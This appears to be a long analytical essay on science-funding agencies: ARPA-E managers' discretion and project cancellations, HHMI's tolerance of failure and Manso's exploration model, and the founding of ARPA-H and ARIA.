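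The reason for the low mark also matters, and an average score doesn't show it. If the third reviewer has found a fatal error in the chemistry, the manager should believe her and disregard the two 5s. If the reviewer works in a distant field or marks everyone harshly, the manager can give the 1 less weight. ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that they sometimes discounted reviews for these reasons, and several managers said they ignored the scores and read the comments.

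Managers tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about. Among proposals with the same average score, an extra point of standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores were spread) raised the chance of selection by 14 percentage points. A more typical difference, about half a point, raised it by around six. The result is fragile, since it stopped being statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews.

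There is better evidence that managers favoured proposals with a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who rated them highly. When the analysis included both the highest and the lowest mark, each extra point in the highest raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest made almost no difference. Managers still tended to agree with the majority of reviewers. In the example, the estimates suggest that ARPA-E would be roughly 20 percentage points more likely to choose the proposal with marks of 5, 5 and 1, although few real proposals divided reviewers so sharply.

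Managers also seem to have given more weight to the idea than to the team. Reviewers' scores for impact and technical merit predicted which projects managers chose, while scores for the team's qualifications and management plan had little or no effect.

If one of three reviewers called some part of a proposal "creative", the proposal's chance of selection was also about 13 percentage points higher than its score would predict. But Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words and only this one stood out, which could have happened by chance.

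None of this proves that managers were reacting to the reviews. They may have read the proposals themselves and happened to like the same ones as the most enthusiastic reviewer.

### Did the promoted projects do worse?

Managers who overrule experts might waste money. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each finished project had published a paper, applied for a patent or made progress towards the market, for instance by raising private money, forming a company or selling a product. They compared promoted projects with the rest, adjusting for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the initial award.

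| Result | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects, in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Progress towards the market | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial loss or gain. The ranges in the last column, calculated from Goldstein and Kearney's standard errors, are wide. For example, promoted projects could be anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to lead to a publication. Goldstein and Kearney's conclusion that promoted projects performed equally well on average is therefore a little too strong.

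Projects that counted as promoted because their lowest mark was low were 14 percentage points less likely to apply for a patent. Goldstein and Kearney reasonably treat this as an exception among fifteen comparisons, but it is also what one would expect if the reviewer who gave the lowest mark was sometimes right.

Even so, it is surprising that the promoted projects did not clearly do worse than the high-scoring ones. Both the reviewers and the manager favoured the high-scoring projects, while only the manager favoured the promoted ones. If the reviewers knew much that the manager did not, the high-scoring projects should have done visibly better.

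Experts' scores do help predict outcomes in other settings. The National Academies cite a study of funded NIH grants by Li and Agha, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. They also cite a hiring study, which found that people hired by managers despite low test scores tended to leave sooner.

ARPA-E's managers may have avoided this problem because they know their fields better than a typical hiring manager knows the applicants. They also manage the projects afterwards, and may work harder to rescue the ones they chose against advice. If so, some of those projects' success is due to active management rather than good selection.

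The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how the demoted proposals would have turned out. Promoted projects could do as well as the other funded projects and still be worse than the proposals they displaced. ARPA-E could learn more by tracking rejected applicants who found money elsewhere, or by choosing at random between some of the proposals on which its managers and reviewers disagree.

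The measures are also short-term. The study counted papers and patents only through 2015, at most six years after any project began, and a new energy technology can take decades to spread. The argument for discretion depends on a few very large successes, which would not show up that soon. The National Academies suggest that promoted projects may eventually have the same average result as the others, but with more large successes and more complete failures. So far there is no sign that managers' discretion did obvious harm at ARPA-E, but it has not been proven to choose better projects either.

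### Stopping a project as an option

A manager who can cancel a project has what economists call a real option, the right but not the obligation to change an investment later. This makes risky ideas cheaper to try.

Suppose a programme funds ten projects at $3 million each, and exactly one will succeed and be worth $25 million. Funding all ten to the end costs $30 million, so the programme loses $5 million. If the manager instead reviews the projects after each has spent $1 million and stops four that are clearly failing, she saves the remaining $2 million on each, or $8 million in total. The programme then costs $22 million and comes out $3 million ahead. Alternatively, she could use the $8 million to fund the first stage of eight new projects.

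Stopping projects early only works if the early results are informative. If the manager learns nothing from the first stage and stops four projects at random, she has a 40% chance of stopping the one that would have succeeded. The average value of the programme falls to $15 million, while its cost is $22 million, which is worse than never stopping anything. This could be a problem in alignment research, where experts often disagree about whether a line of work is making progress.

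ARPA-E stops projects much less often than its reputation suggests. The National Academies report that 25 of 440 projects, just under 6%, ended early. They describe all 440 as completed but elsewhere count only 234 completed projects by the end of 2015, so some may still have been running, and the final share may have been higher. At that rate, a programme of ten projects would lose fewer than one on average. The average award was $2.3 million, so even if all 25 projects had stopped after spending a third of their money, they would have freed only about $38 million out of roughly $1 billion.

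Managers were more likely to give projects extra time and money. On average, budgets grew by $0.2 million and projects ran half a year longer than planned. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. When a team met its targets comfortably, the manager might make the later ones harder.

Each quarter, managers rate every project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it may not recover. Only 7% of the ratings were red. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 66% were still red in the next, 29% had improved to yellow and 5% to green. All but three of the cancelled projects were rated red at the end, but some projects recovered after several red ratings in a row and ran their full term. A rule that cancelled every project after two red ratings would have ended those projects too.

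Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, studied what led managers to change a project. Managers often made changes, especially to timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that they shortened or whose budgets they cut were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects of about the same final size. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would tend to produce less than one that ended with $2 million without having been cut.

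Goldstein and Kearney see this as evidence that active management limits the risk of backing uncertain projects. That is plausible, because managers seem to have cut projects that were already weak. But losing money or time can also disrupt a project, so the cuts may have caused some of the poor results.

Managers may also be reluctant to cancel projects for personal reasons. Jennifer Gerbi, the agency's acting director from 2021 to 2023, wrote in *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology) that closing a project is a personal risk for the manager, because the project's leader may be a peer or a past or future employer. Fixed terms add to this risk, because managers soon return to working among the people whose projects they have judged.

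ARPA-E makes cancellation easier by letting managers move the money to more promising projects. In Gerbi's view, a project that misses its milestones fails only if nobody else learns what the team found out. This view is useful because it lets a manager stop a project without blaming the researchers, but it works only if the team publishes or passes on its negative results.

Because of the short terms, 70% of ARPA-E's projects had at least one change of programme manager. The National Academies expected this to cause problems but found no link between a change of manager and either early termination or a project's final rating. Projects that changed managers were more likely to apply for a patent. That comparison adjusted for each project's planned length but apparently not for extensions, which give a project more time both to change managers and to apply for patents. Gerbi still tried to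 limit turnover during the pandemic by relaxing some term limits and letting staff work remotely. She believes she would otherwise have lost half of her programme managers.

### The National Academies and the start-up study

In 2017 a National Academies committee found clear signs that ARPA-E was making progress, but thought it too young and too small to have achieved its goals. By then a quarter of its teams had raised further funding and about half had published in peer-reviewed journals, according to MIT Technology Review. The committee recommended keeping the three-year terms, Greentech Media reported. It was not asked to do a full cost-benefit analysis or to compare ARPA-E with other uses of the money, so its approval is not evidence that ARPA-E does better than an ordinary grant programme would with the same budget.

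The Department of Energy's fossil fuel office picked up three of the 15 projects in ARPA-E's programme on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants. The department's much larger office for energy efficiency and renewable energy copied several of ARPA-E's methods, including the power to end projects early.

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged in 2018, however, that nobody had yet linked ARPA-E to a success as large as DARPA's most famous ones, such as the internet.

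Goldstein then led a separate study of ARPA-E's start-ups, published in *Nature Energy* in 2020. It compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports that the ARPA-E start-ups produced patents at twice the rate of the others after their awards. But they did no better as businesses than start-ups that had never applied. The study measured business success by whether the start-ups survived, went public or found a buyer, and by how much venture capital they raised.

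The ARPA-E start-ups did better in business than the ones the agency had rejected. Data on what happened to rejected applicants are rare, but this comparison cannot separate good selection from the benefit of the award. The ARPA-E start-ups did about as well as those funded by the efficiency and renewables office, which takes fewer risks. Goldstein considers this important because opponents of ARPA-E tend to assume that risky projects will lose more public money.

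An earlier analysis, *ARPA-E* (2017) by the Washington think tank ITIF, was more favourable. It found that firms with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups and were especially likely to be among the top 10% of fundraisers. A sample of 25 start-ups may be too small to detect an advantage that comes from a few exceptional companies.

ARPA-E objected that the 2020 study left out companies that grew out of university projects. Its main example was QuantumScape, a battery company based on research at Stanford, which was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that she had included only start-ups that already existed when they received the award, so that the comparison would be fair. Her rule does make the groups more comparable, but it excludes some of the companies that an agency funding early research most hopes to create.

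David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme manager, found another $230 million in venture capital that the study had missed. He said the total would nearly double from $984 million if it included the university spin-offs and one company spun out of a large manufacturer. He also found more failures than the study had counted. He argued that a sale is usually a bad sign, because founders who give up often sell their technology for less than it cost to develop.

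Danielson would rather judge the agency by how many billion-dollar companies it helps create. He named three, together worth $8.5 billion, compared with the $3.3 billion ARPA-E had received by then. He likened this to a 19% annual return on taxpayers' money. But taxpayers don't own these companies, and private investors helped pay for their growth. Danielson was also not neutral, since the investment firm he worked for had backed ten ARPA-E start-ups. Still, if the agency aims to produce a few very large successes, the average performance of 25 start-ups is not a good test of it either.

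Arun Majumdar, the agency's first director, said its job was to research breakthrough technologies, not to create businesses. He blamed the lack of money to build large demonstration plants and the lack of buyers for clean technology. DARPA has less of this problem because it has the military as a customer. In 2020 ARPA-E began paying for demonstrations itself. Its first awards were $19.9 million for sodium-ion batteries and $4.6 million for aerial detection of methane leaks.

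### A budget that could disappear

President Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing ARPA-E in his first term, but Congress raised its budget, to $425 million in 2020. His administration also tried to withhold money that Congress had approved, according to Grist. In his second term, it requested $200 million for fiscal year 2026. *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding* (Almeida, 2026), a short news item on a commercial website, reports that Congress provided about $350 million, down from $460 million the year before.

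ARPA-E's supporters point to the private money its projects have attracted. The Association of American Universities, whose members receive some of the agency's grants, reported in March that ARPA-E has given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which have drawn nearly $15.2 billion in private investment (AAU, 2026). Some of these projects would have found investors anyway, but we can't tell from the total how many.

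The threat of abolition has affected how ARPA-E budgets for projects. The National Academies found that ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project, often three years' worth, from a single year's budget in case it gets nothing the next year. DARPA, by contrast, can pay year by year and support a group of related technologies for decades. Setting the money aside protects existing projects, so a budget cut falls mainly on new ones. At the average award size of the agency's early years, the $110 million ARPA-E lost in 2026 would have paid for almost 50 projects.

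## The Howard Hughes Medical Institute: giving the researcher room to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gives researchers the freedom that an ARPA-style agency gives its programme managers. It hires biomedical scientists, pays for their laboratories and lets them decide what to study. A scientist whose idea fails can start on another without an official's approval.

### How an appointment works

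HHMI investigators are scientists who keep their laboratories at their universities but become employees of the institute, which pays their salaries and research budgets. HHMI appoints them for seven years and can renew the appointment indefinitely. Initial terms were usually five years until HHMI lengthened them in 2018, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. In 2024 HHMI chose 26 investigators from nearly 1,000 candidates and committed about $11 million to each, according to GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*.

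An investigator seeking renewal submits five papers with a short statement of why each matters, then presents past work and future plans to a panel of scientists. HHMI (2019) states in its slides on the process that the number of papers and the journals they appeared in do not count. Workshop notes from UC Davis Health also describe a "deletion test" of whether someone else would have answered the same questions at about the same time.

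The panel only advises, as ARPA-E's reviewers do, and HHMI's leaders decide. But HHMI's leaders judge each researcher every seven years, while ARPA-E judges each project every quarter.

Investigators who fail the review keep their full salary and laboratory budget for two more years so they can look for other support. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, investigators who have passed at least two reviews can ask for a final five years instead of facing another review.

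HHMI does not renew every investigator's appointment. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) followed the investigators it appointed between 1993 and 1995. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second, so roughly four in ten had gone after two terms. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first. With only 71 scientists, this is modest evidence, but it fits the investigators' own impression that HHMI was lenient at first and stricter later.

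### Why forgiving failure can encourage exploration

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He instead put nearly all his effort into it, and within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. The reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

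Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the results had not come in time. Another scientist could sensibly have stuck to the two safe projects.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyses this choice mathematically. A researcher works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period she can use a known method, try a new one or do no real work, and the funder sees only the result. The new method is less likely to succeed than the known one at first, but more likely to succeed once it has worked the first time.

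Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, meaning that it succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise it never works. The new method's chance of success on the first attempt is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. If it succeeds, the researcher knows it is good and uses it again. If it fails, it is almost certainly bad, so she would do better to return to the known method.

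If she keeps her funding after a failure, trying the new method gives her 0.38 successes on average in the first period. In the second period, she expects 0.38 × 0.95 from continuing with a good method and 0.62 × 0.5 from returning to the known one. The total is about 1.05, compared with 1.0 from using the known method twice, so she explores.

If failure ends her funding, she can't return to the known method after the new one fails. Trying the new method first then yields 0.38 + 0.38 × 0.95, or about 0.74. The known method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so she chooses the known method.

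Azoulay and colleagues extend the model to a funder that pays for a specific project. The researcher must pursue that project for both periods even if its method fails, so with the same numbers the new method yields only 0.76 successes.

| Funder's rule | Known method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher keeps her funding and may switch | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Failure ends the funding | 0.75 | 0.74 |
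| Researcher must keep to one method | 1.00 | 0.76 |

In this example, tying the researcher to her plan discourages exploration far more than threatening to end her funding does. Real grants, including Capecchi's, hold researchers to their plans less strictly.

The threat of losing funding also matters only for borderline ideas. If the new method's chance of being good is below about 36%, the researcher doesn't try it even if the funder forgives failure. If the chance is much above 40%, she tries it even if failure ends her funding. The range would be wider if losing a grant meant losing more than one period's work, for example because her laboratory closed.

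In Manso's model, a researcher who gets the same reward whatever happens may do nothing, so the reward should still depend on results. To encourage exploration, the funder should reward later success but not early success, because the known method is the most likely way to succeed early. A researcher who fails and then succeeds should earn more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is especially likely to fail at first, the best contract may even pay for an early failure.

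The funder also has to commit in advance. Manso shows that a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive to encourage, and sometimes impossible. The researcher also needs prompt feedback to know when to switch approaches. The threat of dismissal discourages both idleness and exploration. If idleness is the bigger danger, the funder may do best to dismiss people more readily than their prospects alone would justify.

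### Comparing HHMI and NIH scientists

HHMI's long terms, lenient first review and expert feedback resemble the arrangement Manso recommends. To see whether they work, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes from charities such as Pew and Searle. The prizes were small, so the winners still depended on other grants, mostly from the NIH, whose standard grant typically lasted three to five years and paid for a particular project.

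The investigators already had stronger records than the prize winners when HHMI appointed them, with an average of 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1% in their year, compared with 3.7. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their earlier papers, NIH funding, type of laboratory and personal details such as career stage. They dropped four investigators whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of appointment.

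They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators. For example, a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments.

By this method, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 215%, calculated from the published standard error.

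For three years after the appointments, the investigators and the weighted prize winners published at about the same rate. The investigators began to publish more only after four or five years. A funder that compared the two groups after three years, the usual length of an ARPA-E project, would have seen no benefit.

Azoulay and colleagues also looked for signs of failure. They counted a paper as a "flop" if it ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The investigators had roughly a third more flops than comparable prize winners. One investigator, Iva Greenwald of Columbia University, had three flops, although she also published three more papers in the top 1%.

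Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence of riskier research, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. By the same estimation method, the investigators published about 26% more papers overall, so much of the increase in flops may come from publishing more. The number of papers in the least-cited quarter did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The data also omit projects that were abandoned without producing a paper.

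The investigators changed topics more than the prize winners did. The National Library of Medicine assigns keywords to papers, and the overlap between the keywords on earlier and later papers was about 10% lower for the investigators. A wider range of journals cited the investigators' later papers. The keywords on those papers were also newer, but only by about 3%, or roughly seven months for a keyword of typical age.

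### Did HHMI simply choose better scientists?

HHMI tries to hire people who are about to do outstanding work, so its investigators might have outperformed their peers without its money. Azoulay and colleagues answer that they compared each scientist with their own earlier record, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in talent. They add that similar juries had picked the prize winners in the comparison group, and that if HHMI had merely chosen rising stars, its investigators should not have produced more flops.

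These answers only partly meet the objection. The prize juries chose people at the very start of their independent careers, while HHMI's juries usually saw several more years of work, so HHMI's may have noticed promise that publication records did not show. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out. They had no data on the nominees HHMI narrowly rejected, who would have been the best comparison.

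They are more persuasive on whether adventurous scientists sought out HHMI. In the 1990s scientists could not apply themselves, and their universities had to nominate them. HHMI now holds open competitions, so a study of recent investigators would have to account for the possibility that adventurous scientists are more likely to apply.

A bigger difficulty is that the investigators had generous research budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than the NIH-funded scientists. The study therefore shows the effect of the programme as a whole, not of tolerance for failure alone. The changes in topic are better evidence that tolerance mattered, since extra money could have just paid for more of the same research.

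Other research supports parts of the argument. Manso cites a study that found start-ups were more innovative when their venture capitalists tolerated failure. He also cites a laboratory experiment he helped run, in which tolerating early failure and rewarding later success encouraged innovation. Azoulay and Greenblatt's NIH renewal data give the argument mixed support, since the agency penalised risk but not novelty. None of these studies compares HHMI's investigators with a better control group.

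It is also unclear whether HHMI's approach would work for less exceptional scientists. Its reviews take up a lot of eminent scientists' time, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the feedback might get worse if the programme grew. HHMI may soon learn more about how widely its approach works. A current investigator told The Transmitter (*Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for investigator program*) that the next competition would be open only to institutions with at most one HHMI investigator.

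### Forgiving the researcher or forgiving the official

An ARPA-style agency also tolerates failure, but mainly by its own officials. In the worked example, the programme manager is like the researcher who can switch to something else after a failure, and a team that misses its milestones is like the researcher whose funding ends.

The team therefore has a reason to avoid risk, as Martin Marietta did on DARPA's self-driving vehicle, so a manager who chooses a bold goal may still get cautious research.

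Close management can counteract this. In Manso's model, the funder has to forgive failure because it cannot see what the researcher did, but he notes that a funder who sees more clearly can reward the work itself and rely less on results. A programme manager who talks to her teams every week can often tell whether a team tried the new method and failed or never really tried it. She can then stop the project without holding the failure against the researchers when they next apply. This requires the expertise to tell the difference, and an official without it would do better to copy HHMI.

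The manager's incentives only partly match Manso's recommendation. Early failures do her little harm, but she usually leaves before any late success, so the agency has little chance to reward her for it. HHMI, by contrast, can reward an investigator's late success by renewing the appointment.

HHMI's more than 250 investigators can each pursue a different idea, but nobody makes sure that any of them works on a particular problem. An ARPA-style manager can set ten teams to work on one problem by different methods, but if she has chosen the wrong problem, all ten teams are working on it.

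An ARPA-style agency could still borrow HHMI's phase-out. Suppose it stops a three-year, $3 million project after the first year. Paying the team for another six months would cost $500,000 of the $2 million saved and give the researchers time to find other funding. Teams that knew this in advance would have less to lose by trying a riskier method.

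## ARPA-H and ARIA: copying the model into new agencies

Two agencies that began in 2022 are a test of whether the ARPA model can be copied. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is part of the US health department. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is British and funds research in fields from neuroscience to climate. Unlike DARPA, neither has a military ready to buy what it produces.

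### Starting ARPA-H without programme managers

In May 2022 the US health secretary put Adam Russell in temporary charge of ARPA-H. Russell, an anthropologist, had spent 11 years at DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA. He recounts in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology) that his budget was uncertain, his tiny staff had little experience of such agencies, and legislators disagreed about what ARPA-H should do. He did not yet have authority to hire programme managers.

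Russell worried about creating a "cargo cult", an agency that looked like an ARPA but lacked its substance. To avoid that, he needed to know which of DARPA's features mattered, but he found that nobody had good evidence. Scholars and former directors offered plenty of advice, but much of it conflicted. For example, they said an agency should stay agile but also build continuity, and that it should drop many ideas early without dropping any that would have worked.

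Russell decided to treat each piece of advice as a prediction that someone could test, and added six of his own. One is that an agency will do better by hiring people who have moved between fields, because they are more used to learning, even though experts are easy to find and easy to defend as appointments. A former DARPA official who later worked at the Gates Foundation partly agrees in *Embracing Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), a set of replies to Russell. The official writes that experts find it hard to risk failure in their own field because others will say they should have known better, but doubts that Russell's outsiders are suited to turning a proven idea into a finished product.

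Evidence from DARPA gives some reason to prefer insiders. In the studies by Fuchs and by Ebrahimi and colleagues, managers seemed to benefit from already knowing researchers and companies in their field. An outsider would have to build that knowledge from nothing.

A new agency also has to hire support staff, such as contracting and personnel specialists, who Russell says can outnumber programme managers by as much as five to one. At that ratio, DARPA's roughly 100 programme managers would need about 500 support staff.

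### Learning from failure

Russell's main argument is that a failure is useful only if the agency can tell why it happened. He calls such a failure an "intelligible failure". A technical failure, in which a competent attempt doesn't work, differs from a mistake caused by carelessness or incompetence. An agency with no technical failures may be making the mistake of taking too few risks.

He proposes that managers predict each programme's chance of success before it starts and examine afterwards what went right and wrong. Without written forecasts, an agency could explain away unexpectedly high or low success rates. If managers give each of 20 programmes a 20% chance, about four should succeed. If 15 do, the managers were much too pessimistic or set easy targets. If none does, they were probably too optimistic, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were accurate.

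The executive director of the Good Science Project, a research-policy group, suggests in the replies to Russell that funders also separate three kinds of risk:

- Execution risk is the chance that the team cannot do the work, for example because its members lack the skills or quarrel.
- Technical risk is the chance that the idea is impossible at the time.
- Market risk is the chance that the idea works but nobody wants it.

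He thinks an ARPA should accept a lot of technical risk but avoid the other two. His example suggests avoiding market risk is difficult. When researchers reported the odd genetic sequences now called CRISPR in 1993, hardly anyone cared, but the sequences later became the basis of a precise way to edit genes. A funder that insisted on an obvious use would have rejected the early work.

Russell expects willingness to be the biggest obstacle. An agency that records its failures gives its critics evidence to use against it, and an agency with short-term staff has few career officials to defend it. The co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar point in the same set of replies. Federal officials told him they had become more cautious after Solyndra, a solar company with a government loan, failed, even though Tesla had borrowed successfully under the same scheme. He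 notes that DARPA and IARPA come from national security, where secrecy partly protects them from criticism.

That makes DARPA harder to copy in health or energy. But secrecy also stops outsiders from learning what went wrong, so a new agency that obtained it would lose some of what Russell wants from failure. Frank and Brown's RAND study of how these agencies choose programmes recommends openness instead, with agencies explaining to the public why finding a dead end is worth paying for.

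Russell had hoped that ARPA-H would test what makes an ARPA work. *It's a DARPA-filled Week*, written by a friend of his for the Good Science Project, says the agency seemed to have sidelined the question. The remark is brief and gives no details, so it is weak evidence about what ARPA-H has done since.

### Interest groups and missing customers

Russell also predicts that an agency will do worse if powerful supporters tell it what to fund. ARPA-H faced this kind of pressure before it was set up. One of the two people who proposed the agency writes in the replies to Russell that disease charities and many universities refused to support it unless the law steered it towards their interests, and that the Biden administration then pushed it to invest heavily in cancer. The next administration intervened more directly by dismissing ARPA-H's first permanent director, Renee Wegrzyn, in February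 2025.

Supporters who want results within months can also push an agency towards problems that are already nearly solved. Russell thinks George Heilmeier's list of questions for DARPA proposals offers some protection, because a manager may need months to answer them convincingly. But he has heard people call the questions merely suggestive, and has seen managers choose on instinct and then answer the questions to justify their choice. At ARPA-H he added questions about how a technology would spread and how people might misuse it.

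ARPA-H has particular reason to consider how its technologies will spread. *Getting the Most From New ARPAs* (Issues in Science and Technology), by a former head of research at the Department of Defense, explains how DARPA learns what its customers can use. Military officers work at DARPA and then return to their service, and the services share the cost of some projects and often test the prototypes. In health care, hospitals and companies outside ARPA-H's parent department treat most patients, and they have no obligation to lend staff to ARPA-H or try its inventions.

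A health agency could copy some of these arrangements, for instance by bringing in hospital doctors for a year or two. The military's ability to pay for a technology from prototype to purchase would be harder to copy.

### The case against more ARPAs

Paschkewitz and Patt (2023) argue in *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* that the United States should stop founding agencies of this kind. Both are former DARPA programme managers who still admire the agency, but they believe the country's main problem is diffusion, the spread of inventions from the laboratory into wide use. Another agency for producing inventions, they think, would do little to solve it.

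According to research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Europe's great powers were ahead of the United States in invention in the late nineteenth century. The American economy still grew remarkably fast because the country was very good at adopting new technology.

Today, they argue, researchers, investors and companies all have reasons not to pass inventions along. Academics write mainly for other academics. Venture capitalists want very high returns within five to ten years. That approach suits software but failed in clean energy, where venture investment had collapsed by 2016. Most large companies no longer have the research laboratories that used to match new technologies to business needs.

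Paschkewitz and Patt would rather fund something like the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which ran wind tunnels to test aircraft designs in the 1920s and 1930s. It published the results as blueprints and data tables that engineers could use directly. They also want the government to promise to buy certain products before they exist, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines, and to pay for academics to spend a year in industry.

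A bottleneck in diffusion doesn't by itself make new inventions a bad investment. Suppose a country produces 100 inventions and puts 10 of them to use. It could put another 10 to use by doubling either the number it produces or the share it adopts. The better choice depends on the cost of each, and Paschkewitz and Patt do not estimate either. Their historical example is more than a century old, although it does show that a country can grow rich on other people's inventions.

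Their argument has mixed implications for ARPA-H. They accept that venture capital works fairly well in biotechnology and report that the share of top-selling drugs developed outside the big pharmaceutical companies rose from 15% to 80% in 20 years. Promising drugs therefore have a better route to market than promising batteries. But a public agency has less to add where private money is plentiful, which is why Azoulay and colleagues doubted that drug development needed an ARPA. The case for ARPA-H is strongest in areas of health that investors avoid.

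*A Focus on Diffusion Capacity* (Issues in Science and Technology), by the chief executive of Speculative Technologies, a private research organisation, replies that an ARPA can work on diffusion too. Paschkewitz and Patt cite SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers formed in the late 1980s, as an example of what the government should do instead, but he points out that DARPA led its creation. ARPA-E employs advisers who work with programme managers on how a technology will reach the market, and a manager elsewhere could use her freedom to work on this too.

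A senior executive at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, goes further and argues in the same collection for another ARPA, which would work on important technologies such as semiconductors and AI whether or not a particular department needed them. The new agency would not depend on a single customer, but having one is what gives DARPA its clear mission.

Manufacturing shows why the answer may differ between fields. The United States already has 17 institutes that help turn working prototypes into products. Bonvillian (2025), in *Could an ARPA Help Resurrect US Manufacturing*, says that they are less effective because federal agencies have not funded enough of the earlier research they could build on. ARPAs usually fund that stage, from the first experiments to a prototype. Diffusion in manufacturing is therefore limited partly by a shortage of inventions.

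Frank and Brown find that the independence and willingness to take risks that make ARPAs useful also make them unreliable sources of finished technology, so other organisations have to develop the work further. They advise governments not to judge an ARPA by whether its parent department buys the results, since purchasing rules and established habits can keep a good technology from being adopted. This is fair to the agency, but if the government counts neither adoption nor the rate of success, the agency needs another way to show that it spends money well, and post-mortems are the obvious candidate.

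### Private versions and focused research organisations

The chief executive of Speculative Technologies concedes that the United States may not need another government ARPA. He thinks public agencies collect rules over time, face constant scrutiny from legislators, can write only certain kinds of contract, and may come to prefer established universities and companies. DARPA's experience after 1984 supports him, though he runs a private organisation and so has an interest in the argument. Private organisations avoid many of these problems, but they have to keep their donors happy, and donors can interfere as much as politicians do.

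Some philanthropists have tried focused research organisations, which are non-profits that exist for a fixed period to remove one defined technical obstacle. Paschkewitz and Patt treat these organisations as part of the same trend as the new ARPAs. A focused research organisation has one team working full time on one job, whereas a programme manager might pay ten outside teams to try ten methods and move money between them.

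That arrangement suits a task that needs steady engineering more than competing ideas, such as building a tool or a large dataset for a whole field. It is a worse choice when nobody knows which method will work, because a single organisation has fewer alternatives if its first approach fails. The organisation's founders may also be reluctant to close it early, whereas a programme manager who stops one project still has nine others.

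### ARIA's freedom and its missing mission

ARIA was the idea of Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. According to *A new UK research agency*, by the trade body ADS, Cummings told MPs that he wanted ARIA to resemble the ARPA of 1958, which had given people room to find problems that needed solving.

Critics objected early on that ARIA had no mission. Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, told a parliamentary committee about the value of pursuing a goal through science and engineering. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Second sitting) Debate* (2021) records the MP Stephen Flynn's reply that the bill creating ARIA did not appear to contain such a goal.

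The objection has some force, since Joshua Elliott had heard that the lack of a clear mission helped destroy HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's imitation of DARPA. But a programme can have a precise goal even if its agency doesn't. The lack of an overall mission matters more when directors have to choose between programmes. ARPA-E's directors can ask which programme would do more for energy, but ARIA's leaders may have to compare a medical device with a way of cooling the planet.

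The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 gives ARIA protections that ARPA-E lacks. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until ten years after the Act became law, though they could still cut its budget. The Act also allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure.

A small agency that takes large risks needs that time. Research Professional News' *Peer says exempting Aria from FOI rules engenders mistrust* (2021) reports that the government originally planned to give ARIA £800 million. At about £50 million per programme, the figure in ARIA's recent recruitment drive, this would pay for at most 16 programmes. Russell says the unofficial consensus is that 5% to 30% of an ARPA's programmes should succeed. If each of the 16 had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all would fail is 44%, compared with about 0.3%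 if each had a 30% chance. A government that closed the agency after 16 failures might be closing one that had only been unlucky, and it could not tell unless it knew why the programmes had failed.

ARIA is also exempt from Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a public body. The government argued that such requests were not the right way to scrutinise an agency with so few staff. A member of the House of Lords warned that the exemption would "engender mistrust". The news site Democracy for Sale later won a legal challenge, so ARIA must answer requests for environmental information.

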